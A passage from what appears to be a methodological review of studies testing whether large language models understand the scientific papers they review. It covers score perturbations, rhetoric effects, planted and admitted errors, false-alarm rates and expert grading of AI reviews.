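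Dycke and Gurevych discuss a conflict between their results and earlier work, which reported that GPT-4o-mini found about 40% of known errors. They attribute the difference to the kind of error, since a model can recognise a wrong textbook formula from memory without following the paper's reasoning. That is plausible, but part of the gap could come from the measure, because an average over whole reviews can barely change even when a system names a fair number of individual flaws.

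They also argue that a system whose reviews don't change when flaws are added will fail on real papers too, because the constructed flaws are supposed to be easier to catch. That does not follow for the milder edits. Authors often write that their method beats all existing ones, and a busy human reviewer might let that claim pass, whereas a real paper may have a flaw that invalidates its main result. No human reviewers took the same test, so we don't know how much the flaws would have changed a competent specialist's review.

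### Testing for a change and testing for none

Six months earlier, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, had looked only at scores. They used GPT-4o to damage 508 accepted ICLR 2024 papers in three ways and to write the reviews. The table gives the average change in each score. The overall rating runs from 1 to 10 and the other scores from 1 to 4.

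| Damage to the paper | Contribution | Soundness | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated novelty | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Missing technical details | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Typing errors and disorder | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The largest change, 0.07 points, is what would result if seven papers in a hundred lost a single point and the rest lost none.

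The researchers applied two statistical tests. A directional test asks whether scores moved the way they should. Theirs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, takes the change for each paper, ranks the changes by size, and compares the total rank of the falls with that of the rises. If the damage had no effect, the two totals should be similar. An invariance test asks whether scores stayed put when they should have. It is needed because failing to find a change is not the same as showing that there was none. The researchers first set a margin δ within which a change is too small to matter, and then tested whether the data rule out both a true average change of −δ or lower and one of +δ or higher. If so, the scores count as equivalent:

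−δ < true average change < +δ

Dycke and Gurevych ran no test of this second kind, so their result remains "no effect found" rather than "no effect larger than this".

In the February study, eleven of the twelve changes counted as equivalent to zero. This is the right outcome for the effect of typing errors on the soundness score, but a failure for the effect of missing technical details. The margins were generous, though, at half a point for the scores from 1 to 4 and a full point for the overall rating, which is enough to decide whether a paper gets in.

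The twelfth change was a significant fall in the presentation score after technical details were removed. Li and colleagues call this their most significant finding, and conclude that the model mistook a flaw in soundness for a flaw in writing. The table gives little support for that. The average change over 508 papers rounds to zero, which means a net loss of two or three points across the set if each paper counts once, and it is hard to see how so small a loss could be significant.

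A second experiment, in which GPT-4o acted as a meta-reviewer, shows why neutral edits are necessary. A meta-reviewer reads the paper, the human reviews and the authors' reply, then recommends a decision. Damaging the paper raised the scores GPT-4o gave it. With the simplest prompt, exaggeration added 0.34 points, missing details 0.36 and typing errors 0.32. Three very different kinds of damage had nearly the same effect, so the cause is probably something they share, such as GPT-4o having rewritten the text. The result for missing details, seen alone, could be mistaken for evidence that GPT-4o rewards missing methods. By contrast, the score fell by 1.65 points when the researchers turned a positive human review into a strong rejection, so the model responded far more to a verdict stated in a review than to damage it would have had to find in the paper.

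### Changing the rhetoric and keeping the evidence

If reviews depend on what a paper claims and why, wording the same evidence more confidently should not change how sound the reviewer judges the paper to be. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with much newer models in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*. They took 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, chosen to cover the full range of human scores, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite them. Each rewrite pushed one feature of the writing in one of two directions, for example towards bolder or more cautious claims of novelty. Further rounds of rewriting brought the total to 4,200 manuscripts, including the originals. Five models reviewed them: GPT-5.5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

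The table shows the average change in the overall rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, under an ordinary reviewing prompt.

| Feature | Bolder or fuller version | More cautious or plainer version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of novelty | +0.13 | −0.34 | 0.47 |
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.20 | −0.26 | 0.46 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.15 | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.16 | +0.05 | 0.11 |
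| Technical register | +0.13 | +0.03 | 0.10 |
| Complex vocabulary and syntax | +0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Scores depended on how strongly the paper stated its case, while fancy vocabulary had almost no effect. Cautious wording lowered scores more than bold wording raised them. Across both prompts the researchers tried, switching between more and less emphasis on the evidence changed the chance of a rating of 6 or higher by 13 percentage points. The ratings for soundness and contribution also moved more than the rating for presentation, so the reviewers were not simply rewarding better writing with a higher presentation rating.

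A second, strict prompt told the reviewer to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average rating fell by 1.36 points, but the effect of rhetoric did not shrink consistently, and the gap for evidence grew to 0.72.

These gaps are several times larger than the 0.07 points that GPT-4o took off for missing technical details in 2025. The comparison is loose, since the models and papers differ and the 2026 rewrites covered the whole manuscript. Still, it suggests another reason why the August 2025 test found nothing. Many soundness-critical edits also make a paper bolder, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or by claiming that a method beat all its rivals when it beat only some. If a reviewer takes off half a point for the unsupported claim and adds half a point for the confident tone, the score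 stays the same. Switching the spelling doesn't control for this. One could check by comparing edits that inflate a claim with edits that weaken a result, since only the first kind would gain points for boldness.

Li and colleagues instructed the rewriting models to preserve methods, values and findings, but their automatic checks covered only items such as citations, labels and file paths, so the rewrites may have changed more than the rhetoric. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, describe a pilot in which a model rewrote 28 whole papers under similar instructions. None passed their checks, because the rewrites had altered hedges, qualified claims of novelty differently, or presented intended work as completed. If something similar happened in the rhetoric study, a few of the cautious versions actually claimed less, and a lower rating for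 contribution would be correct. The gaps would then overstate the effect of rhetoric alone by an unknown amount.

Sensitivity to rhetoric also doesn't show that a model failed to follow the argument, since people can understand a paper and still be impressed by its tone. But a change in the score is poor evidence about comprehension unless the experimenter has held the tone constant.

### Trying many versions of the same edit

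Most of these studies made each kind of edit with a single fixed instruction. In *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that this hides the reviewers' weaknesses. They rewrote only the abstracts of ICLR 2024 papers, using six strategies such as wordiness, overclaiming and appeals to social benefit. With one fixed template per strategy, the average score usually fell slightly, which looks as if the reviewers detected the manipulation.

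OpenReviewer, a small model with extra training on reviews, lowered its scores by 0.10 points on average when the abstract became more complex. But papers it had originally rated above its own mean lost 0.53 points, and those it had rated below its mean gained 0.59.

Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even if the model had no weakness for persuasion. An unusually low first score is often partly bad luck, so the next score will tend to be higher whatever the edit. The rhetoric study shows the same pattern, and there Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Chen and colleagues believe they eliminated it by turning off random sampling, so that the model always gives the same review to the same text. But the score can still depend on accidents of wording, which change when the abstract is rewritten. Comparing a bold rewrite with a cautious one avoids the problem, because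 any luck in the original's score cancels out.

Chen and colleagues then tried up to ten wordings of each strategy on 93 papers with three of the reviewing systems. They counted a paper as vulnerable if any wording raised its score. The fixed template had missed between 53% and 76% of the vulnerable papers, depending on the strategy and the system.

This figure needs a baseline too. If a reviewer's score rose by chance after one edit in ten, trying ten versions would raise the score at least once for 65% of papers, while a single template would do so for 10%. The template would then miss about 85% of the "vulnerable" papers, though none of them has any particular weakness. A fair control would count how often the best of ten neutral rewrites of each abstract raises the score. The study includes something close to this, a search through ordinary paraphrases. The researchers' own method, which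 uses earlier results to choose its next strategy, beat that search whenever it had more than one attempt. So persuasion had some effect beyond the luck of repeated tries, but the missed share doesn't measure how much.

Tests of comprehension should vary the wording and average the results rather than keep the most dramatic case. A reviewer might catch "the drug causes the fall" and miss "the fall reflects the drug's action". An experimenter who used only one version would mistake an effect of the phrasing for a fact about the reviewer. The study's definition of a harmless edit also needs care, because Chen and colleagues class overclaiming with edits that preserve the meaning, yet describe it as making claims that exceed the scope of the work. Dycke and Gurevych would count such an edit as soundness-critical. A reviewer who understood the paper may therefore be right to lower the score after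 overclaiming.

### Traces of the edit

Editing a paper to remove evidence can leave visible damage. Yang and Wang had a model delete the evidence for one claim in each of 198 papers, and only 102 of the edited papers passed automatic checks. One of the researchers inspected 20 of those 102 and found that six still had visible damage, such as a connecting word with nothing to connect, an incorrect count of experiments, or an empty heading. A reviewer that marks such a paper down may be reacting to this damage rather than to the missing evidence.

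This objection counts against studies that find an effect. It does little to explain the August 2025 result, because traces of editing should have made the critical versions look worse, yet the reviews did not change.

The best protection is a neutral edit that leaves the same kind of trace. Yang and Wang paired each deletion with a sham, the removal of about the same amount of background text. For an altered claim, the equivalent is to have the same model reword the same sentence without changing its meaning. Dycke and Gurevych used different models for the two kinds of edit and changed different passages. Using different models can matter. In the rhetoric study, emphasising the evidence raised ratings by 0.32 points when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and by 0.08 when GPT-5.5 did.

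Very fine scores do not solve the problem of small effects either. Yang and Wang used two small models that predict the probability of acceptance, so even a slight change is visible. But at the reduced numerical precision of their planned tests, most of the response to a rewritten paragraph was rounding error, and they had to repeat the calculations at full precision. Even then, one of the models showed no detectable agreement with a simpler predictor about which rewrites were improvements, although the two ranked whole papers similarly. Agreement about whole papers is therefore weak evidence of how a scorer responds to edits.

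### What newer reviewers notice and what they score

A model may also notice a flaw but not mention it or let it affect the score. Dycke and Gurevych point out that a review can't cover everything, so it might discuss a lack of novelty and leave out a problem with the logic. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, examined both the text and the scores of reviews by three models from late 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. They took 60 papers that appeared after the models' training data ended and changed one or five numbers in the prose, so that each changed number contradicted the rest of the paper. With five wrong numbers, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them. The score fell by at most about 3 points out of 100.

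The count includes numbers quoted in a review's summary, where the model may have repeated the wrong figure as fact, so it doesn't show that the models noticed the errors without penalising them. A small penalty may also be fair, because authors can correct a few wrong numbers in an afternoon if the tables are right. The score was in any case insensitive. Even removing the experiments section and every table lowered it by less than 10 points with each of the three models. The researchers had set 10 points in advance as the minimum drop for a reviewer to count in their main test.

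To help separate these cases, the experimenter can ask the model after the review whether each version's stated conclusion follows from the reported results, and why. A model that answers correctly for both versions could see the flaw but left it out of the review. A model that answers yes for both either overlooked the relevant passage or didn't recognise the bad inference. Dycke and Gurevych admit that their own test can't distinguish these two failures.

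The models in these studies are often older than the publication dates suggest. The August 2025 study appeared in a journal in 2026, but its AI reviewers date from 2025 or earlier, and two of them are built on Llama 2 and Phi-4. The February 2025 results come from GPT-4o, with a supplementary test on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Chen and colleagues published in September 2026 but tested GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-32B and systems of similar age. Only the rhetoric study and *PaperAnchor* cover models from 2026, and neither edited papers so that their results no longer supported their conclusions. Nobody seems to have rerun the August 2025 test on current models.

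There are signs that they would do better, at least in the text of the review. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions named 61% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine learning papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a rate of 60% for planted reasoning errors with a plain prompt. A system that names flaws this often should show a clear effect on at least the first of Dycke and Gurevych's three measures, the number of points about research logic. It is less certain that its scores would also change, since the Claude models' scores changed so little.

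## Finding errors that are known to be there

An experimenter who knows of a specific error in a paper can learn something from a single review by checking whether it identifies that error. The experimenter may have planted the error in a sound paper, or the authors may have admitted it after publication.

Reviews can vary in how closely they identify an error. Suppose someone alters the drug trial paper so that its discussion reports lower blood pressure at all four hospitals, while the results still show a fall at only one.

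- Mention: "The authors found lower blood pressure at all four hospitals." The review covers the passage but repeats the error as fact.
- Flag: "The claim about the four hospitals is unconvincing." The review objects to the right passage but gives no reason.
- Explanation: "The discussion claims a fall at all four hospitals, but the results show none at three of them."

A model may flag the right passage by chance with a stock remark, but it is hard to explain the error correctly without using the results. Not all studies require an explanation, so their detection rates are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* has one of the stricter rules, counting a detection only if the comment quotes the altered text and an AI judge rates its explanation at least 3 out of 5.

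### Asking for a review or asking about errors

*ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023), an early test of this kind, used 13 short computer science papers that the researchers wrote themselves, each with one deliberate error. They asked GPT-4 to check whether the claims were correct, and it found the error in 7 papers. That count is generous, because they asked three versions of the question three times each and counted a success if any of the nine answers named the error. With the plainest version, 13 of 39 answers named the error. GPT-4 also raised false alarms on two papers. The six papers it failed on did not include a full proof of the false claim, so there was no broken step to find. GPT-4 would have needed outside knowledge to see the problem, so those failures are weak evidence about whether it understood the text.

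The pilot for this study is more relevant to reviews. Its paper claimed that any method of searching a sorted list of m numbers needs at least √m comparisons in the worst case. This is false, because binary search, which halves the list at every step, needs only about log₂ m comparisons, or about 20 instead of 1,000 for a million numbers. When Liu and Shah asked for a review, GPT-4 called the result "quite impressive" and recommended conditional acceptance. It mentioned the speed of binary search but treated √m as an improvement. When they asked whether the claims were correct, GPT-4 replied that √m is worse than binary search and that the claimed minimum contradicts established knowledge.

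Anyone who saw only the review would have concluded that GPT-4 could not recognise the error. When a review fails to object to an error, the reason may therefore be what the model was asked to do, not a lack of comprehension. But this was one paper, and the direct question came with an instruction to think step by step, which the request for a review did not. The extra reasoning may have helped as much as the question.

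Zubeldia and colleagues made a much larger comparison in 2026, with 357 errors planted in 30 papers. Each model received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the percentage of errors found.

| Model | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
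| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

On the machine learning papers, Gemini named only about a fifth as many errors in its ordinary reviews as it did under detailed instructions. Suppose the errors it can find are exactly those it found under detailed instructions. It would then omit an error it can find from an ordinary review about 78% of the time. A model that can't find the error always omits it, so an omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.78 and lowers a 50% chance that the model could find the error only to 44%.

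Detailed instructions invite criticism, but they also tell the model which checks to make, and knowing what to check is part of a reviewer's job. Zubeldia and colleagues let Opus 4.7 run code with both the short request and the long one. On the astrophysics papers, it wrote no scripts after the short request and 21 after the long one, and its detection rate rose from 29% to 61%.

The way a model is asked doesn't explain every failure either. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a short instruction to cross-check the paper's numbers and figures raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2% of 145 planted errors. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, still missed 78% of errors that the study had verified to be detectable. When a model misses an error after a direct question, that is better evidence against comprehension than when it leaves the error out of a review.

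### Errors that authors admitted

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes researchers make. When authors withdraw a paper from arXiv, a public repository of research papers, they can leave a comment explaining why. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, collected 1,225 withdrawn papers whose comments identified an error that a reader could find in the manuscript. They tested five models on 245 of these papers, about half in mathematics.

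Each model listed up to five critical problems per paper. Two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, then compared each problem with the authors' comment, and a match counted only if both accepted it. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming the admitted error in 48.2% of papers when it read the PDF and 50.6% when it read the LaTeX source. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 39.2% on the PDFs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 11.0%; it reported no problems in 65% of the papers.

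Requiring both judges to agree made a large difference. For o3's answers on the PDFs, Gemini alone would have accepted a match in 80.4% of papers, and o3 alone in 50.2%. In one case Gemini accepted a complaint about an unnumbered equation as a match for a comment about equation 13, on the grounds that the two were probably the same equation.

Full reviews of the same papers contain far fewer of the admitted errors than answers to a direct request for errors. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested several reviewing systems on the 211 papers of up to 30 pages. One of them, the AI Scientist reviewer running on o4-mini, named the admitted error in 9% of the papers. When Zhang and Abernethy asked o4-mini directly for critical errors, it named the admitted error in about 40% of papers. Both figures come from the same judge, o3. The comparison is not controlled, because the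 AI Scientist system merges several reviews into one and may drop some of their points. But Zhang and Abernethy used a harder set, which included the longer papers, so the gap is still good evidence that reviews leave out errors a model can find.

Some comments are too vague to show whether a model found the right reason. One said only that Lemma 9 had a flaw. A review by Teo and colleagues' system said that the correctness of Lemmas 7 and 9 was "not convincingly established", and the judge did not count this as an exact match. The system's match rate rose from 16% to 26% under a looser rule that accepted similar problems. The looser rule is fairer to reviews like this one, but it also gives credit for flagging a problem without explaining it correctly.

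A bigger problem is that the models may have learned about the errors in training. The papers date from 2007 to 2024 and the withdrawal comments are public, so the training data could include those comments or later papers that refuted the results. Zhang and Abernethy turned off web search and argue that models rarely memorise individual documents.

Some later evidence supports them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In over 80% of cases the models answered that the article had not been retracted, and when they were right, their reasons were often wrong. Remembered retraction notices are therefore unlikely to explain most of o3's successes, although o3 was not among the models tested. But a model can have learned that a theorem is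 false without having learned that a particular paper was withdrawn. Giving the model only the title and abstract would show how often such knowledge is enough to name the error.

### Inserting a contradiction

If an experimenter invents an error, nobody can have discussed it online beforehand. Teo and colleagues used a four-step process to insert 1,164 contradictions into 257 papers from leading AI conferences.

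1. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each paper into a graph of its claims, evidence, methods and experimental details, with links showing what supports what.
2. The researchers measured how many links separated each point from the nearest main claim and picked one point at random at each distance.
3. GPT-4.1 rewrote the paragraph containing that point so that it contradicted the point.
4. The researchers put the new paragraph into the paper and produced a new PDF, with one contradiction per copy.

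In one paper, for example, the authors said their improved algorithms had the same computational complexity as the originals. The altered paragraph said the complexity was higher, which would remove much of the reason to use them.

The reviewing systems had to write ordinary reviews. The system from Teo and colleagues runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and reads each paper first for an outline and then in detail before writing its review. The table shows the percentage of contradictions that the reviews found.

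| System | In a main claim | One link away | Two links away | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system, best of four reviews | 73 | 47 | 32 | 41 |
| New system, one review | 61 | 32 | 20 | 28 |
| LLM-Review with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 23 | 8 | 16 |
| LLM-Review with GPT-4.1 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| AgentReview with GPT-4o | 15 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Teo and colleagues use the two LLM-Review rows to measure how much the choice of model matters. But the GPT-4.1 version cut off papers after 6,500 tokens, while the Claude version received untruncated text. Some contradictions may have been in the text that was cut, so the gap between the rows doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

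They also take the fall in detection with distance as a sign that their graph ranks errors correctly by severity, but there is a simpler possible explanation. Authors repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a contradiction of a main claim conflicts with many sentences, while a contradiction of an experimental detail may conflict with only one. A model that only compared statements would show the same pattern. It could notice that "the same complexity" conflicts with "a higher complexity" without understanding why the algorithm is fast.

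Synthetic edits may also be easier to spot than real mistakes. Human raters judged that 34% of 50 contradictions did not flow naturally from the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

### Why outlines are hard to score

o3 judged whether each review had caught the contradiction, given the review, the original paragraph and the altered one. To choose a judge, Teo and colleagues had their system write reviews and outlines of 26 unmodified papers. They then asked several models whether these texts had caught 130 contradictions that were not in the papers, so the right answer was always no.

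The judges made more mistakes with outlines than with reviews. An outline covers more of the paper, so it is more likely to mention the affected content even when its writer noticed no contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 93% of the time for reviews and 72% for outlines, while o3 was right 99.9% and 97.4% of the time. With Gemini as the judge, a system that found nothing could appear to have found 28% of the errors by writing thorough outlines.

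In one of the wrong verdicts, for example, the contradiction was the removal of a scaling factor, γ, from an equation. GPT-4.1 decided that an outline of the intact paper had identified the missing γ. But the outline's criticism was of a "logical inconsistency" in the paper's reasons for using a single γ, which assumes that γ is there. A judge who looks only for the right topic and a critical tone will count this as a success.

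The chosen judge, o3, also missed some real successes, recognising them only 86.8% of the time in a set of 50 reviews that had correctly identified the contradiction. If that holds for the whole test, the new system found the contradiction with a single review about 33% of the time, not 28%.

### Finding errors by volume

A high detection rate can also come from complaining about nearly everything. It needs a second figure beside it:

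detection rate = wrong statements that the model calls wrong / all wrong statements

false-alarm rate = sound statements that the model calls wrong / all sound statements

Imagine a paper with 40 statements that a reviewer could check, of which 4 are wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 30 | 4 |
| Wrong statements found | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 50% |
| Sound statements called wrong | 27 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
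| False-alarm rate | 75% | about 6% |

Model A finds most of the errors, but choosing 30 statements at random would find three on average. The likelihood ratio of a complaint is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For model A this is 1, so its complaint about a statement is no evidence that the statement is wrong. For model B it is 9. Model B understood more of the paper, or at least checked it better, although a ranking by detection rate alone would put it second.

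*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, November 2026) reports a test of AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort found the most errors, 71, but made 512 comments. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 with 227 comments, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found 30 with 125. Systems that made more comments generally found more errors, though GPT-5.5 without reasoning made 704 comments and found only 66. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were correct, so we can't tell which system was best at distinguishing real errors from false ones.

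One remedy is to limit the number of answers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) asked models for at most ten short excerpts likely to contain the error, with the most serious first. GPT-5 located the planted error in 19.2% of 713 papers with its first three excerpts and in 39.1% with all ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose only from 15.7% to 19.8%, so GPT-5's large lead at ten excerpts came mostly from its later guesses. These rates are low partly because Xi and colleagues discarded any error that the model that inserted it could find again. The test scores location, so a model can succeed without explaining what is wrong.

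It is harder to measure false alarms in a whole paper, because nobody can list all its sound statements and a published paper may contain real errors that nobody planted. A complaint that misses the planted error may still be right. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore had the models review clean copies too, and judged each definite complaint separately. They report the share of complaints that were false, which is a different quantity from the false-alarm rate above. (For model A it would be 90%.)

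This share was below 10% for most systems, so the better models did not find errors mainly by inventing them. But the figure excludes complaints that were vague or that the judges found ambiguous. Complaints about mathematics were also less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in the astrophysics papers and 67% in the machine learning papers.

Users also notice false alarms. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* describes a public reviewing tool whose users voted against 283 comments. An AI judge classed 109 of these as false positives, more than in any other category. Since users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, these votes don't show how common false alarms were.

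### Results with the newest models

The best recent figures are for errors in short calculations. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tests whether models can detect errors in medical physics, using equal numbers of correct and faulty cases. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, each detected at least 96.7% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct cases. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore at least 24, far higher than for either invented model above.

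Most of the planted errors were large, with 85% changing the final result by 5% or more. Even a model that is excellent at telling faulty calculations from sound ones can raise mostly false alarms where errors are rare. With a ratio of 24, an alarm would be right 96% of the time if half the calculations were wrong, but only about 20% of the time if one in a hundred were wrong.

A short calculation also has everything relevant in one place, but a reviewer must first find the conflicting statements in a paper. Nobody seems to have published a comparable result for these five models on whole papers that scores their explanations of the errors as well as the locations they give. Among single models, GPT-5.5 has the best rates on whole papers, between about 60% and 81%, depending on the errors and the instructions. A system that Zubeldia and colleagues built from three companies' models did better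 on the astrophysics papers, finding 71% of the errors. These rates show that the failures of 2023 and 2025 are a poor guide to what current models can find.

A model can catch some planted errors without understanding the paper, so a success is not always evidence of comprehension. Zubeldia and colleagues planted false statements about cited work, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 18% of them in astrophysics but 58% in machine learning. General knowledge of the field was enough to detect 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics, so the higher rate in machine learning partly reflects what the model already knew. Experimenters can screen out such errors by showing the model each altered sentence without the paper and removing the errors it catches.

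Deleted information poses the opposite difficulty, because there may be no wrong sentence to find. In the study by Litvak, every system missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, which helps readers rule out selective reporting. A careful reviewer might well ask about this, but many honest researchers never include such a statement, so a model that doesn't ask may still have understood everything in the paper.

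## Expert scientists grade the reviews

Counting the planted errors a review catches doesn't assess the rest of the review. For that, an expert in the field has to check each criticism against the paper, which is slow and expensive. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours checking human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. Their verdicts, published in May 2026, are the strongest evidence so far that AI reviews reflect comprehension, because a review that only sounds expert should do badly when an expert checks each point.

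### How the scientists judged each criticism

The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences, and 73 of the 82 had appeared in *Nature Communications*. Each had public peer reviews and a public preprint that predated the review. The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They received the preprint with any supplementary files and code, and they could run programs and search the web. They were instructed to give at most five criticisms, with the most important first, and not to speculate when uncertain. They were also instructed to avoid limitations already stated in the paper unless these were significant, which discouraged the easiest kind of copying.

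The researchers split the human reviews into review items by hand, following bullet points, paragraph breaks and words such as "First". The AI reviews already came as separate items. A scientist from the paper's own subfield then answered up to three questions about each item:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt counted as a no.
2. If so, is it significant (2 points), marginally significant (1) or not significant (0)?
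3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the item give enough evidence?

An item was "fully positive" if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence. Each scientist also picked the paper's best and worst human reviews, called the "top-rated human" and "lowest-rated human" in the study. The table gives averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
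|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. For GPT-5.2, this advantage outweighed the extra errors and gave it a statistically significant lead over the top-rated human in fully positive items. Claude and Gemini were level with the top-rated human on that measure, and all three models beat the lowest-rated human.

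The limit of five items probably helped the AI reviewers, although the researchers describe it as a stricter bar for them. A human reviewer who names five serious problems and then lists ten small corrections has a lower rate of fully positive items than one who stops after five. The top-rated humans produced far more fully positive items in total (544 out of 1,139) than GPT-5.2 (259 out of 442). (Items that two scientists graded count twice.) A fairer comparison would use only the five most important items from each human review.

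The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI because the annotation sheet labelled them. Even without labels, the format would have identified them, since every AI item had a claim followed by quotations and comments. This could have biased the grades in either direction. A scientist who distrusts AI may look harder for mistakes, but a scientist may also give more weight to a criticism backed by three quotations than to the same point made in a single sentence.

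Two scientists graded the same items for 27 of the papers. They agreed on correctness for 85.8% of items, but they would have agreed on about 80% by chance because both marked most items as correct. Their correctness grades were more reliable for AI items, with agreement beyond chance of 0.47 (where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.12 for human items. They gave the same grade for significance only 59.9% of the time. The AI reviewers' main advantage is in significance, where the experts agreed least. Random disagreement would not create this advantage, but a shared tendency to favor detailed presentation could.

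### Where the figure of 48.6% comes from

After grading the individual items, each scientist ticked the AI reviews that were at least as good overall as the best human review. GPT-5.2 got a tick in 48.6% of 109 judgments. The team's own summary, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, also describes this figure as a judgment on the full review. Because ties also earned a tick, the figure doesn't show how often GPT-5.2's review was better. In slightly more than half of the judgments, the scientist thought GPT-5.2's review was worse than the best human one.

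This figure is separate from the scores on PeerReview Bench, an automated benchmark that the researchers built from the experts' grades. In the benchmark, an AI judge decides which of a model's items are fully positive. Precision is the share of the model's items judged fully positive, and recall is the share of the human reviewers' fully positive items that the model also raises. The benchmark combines the two into one score, F1, the same way *RPC-Bench* combines correctness and completeness.

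| Model | Fully positive items, experts | Whole review at least as good as the best human's, experts | Fully positive items, AI judge | Benchmark F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 32.1% | 75.5% | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 30.3% | 53.4% | 44.1 |

The experts ranked GPT-5.2 first, but Claude scores highest on the benchmark. The AI judge also accepted far more of GPT-5.2's items than the scientists had. The benchmark uses 78 of the 82 papers and a slightly later version of the reviewing software, but these differences seem too small to explain a gap of 29 points. The judge's instructions are a more likely cause, since under them almost any criticism that would improve the paper counts as significant. High precision on the benchmark therefore doesn't show that experts would accept a model's criticisms.

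Low recall doesn't indicate poor comprehension either, because the average paper has ten fully positive human items and a model limited to five can rarely cover them all. When GPT-5.4 could raise up to 15 items, its recall rose from 27% to 42% with no loss of precision.

### What the experts praised and criticised

The scientists' written comments are more useful than the averages for judging comprehension, because they show what went wrong. The most common complaint, in 54 comments, was that an AI reviewer didn't know what a field treats as normal. Claude, for example, objected that an ecology paper based global projections on weak models, whose main factors explained between 5% and 36% of the variation. The expert replied that the AI "does not understand how hard ecology is" and that 36% is impressive. Claude had read the figures correctly and seen which conclusion depended on them. Its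 lack of experience in ecology is a serious fault in a reviewer, but it is little evidence of whether Claude understood this paper.

In another 46 comments, experts called the AI reviewers' demands too harsh or outside the paper's scope. One example involved a brain-imaging study of psychiatric disorders that used gene-expression data from healthy donors. Claude objected that the disorders may change gene expression. The expert agreed that this was accurate but thought it unhelpful because the authors could not realistically fix the problem. Here too, the criticism reflects a sound reading of the paper.

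Some of the false claims that information was missing are more worrying. In a study of future air pollution in China, Claude complained that the authors had ignored a known bias in climate models. The paper describes a correction for that bias and gives an equation for it. The complaint would be reasonable for many papers that use these models, so Claude probably relied on what it knew about such papers and missed the correction in this one.

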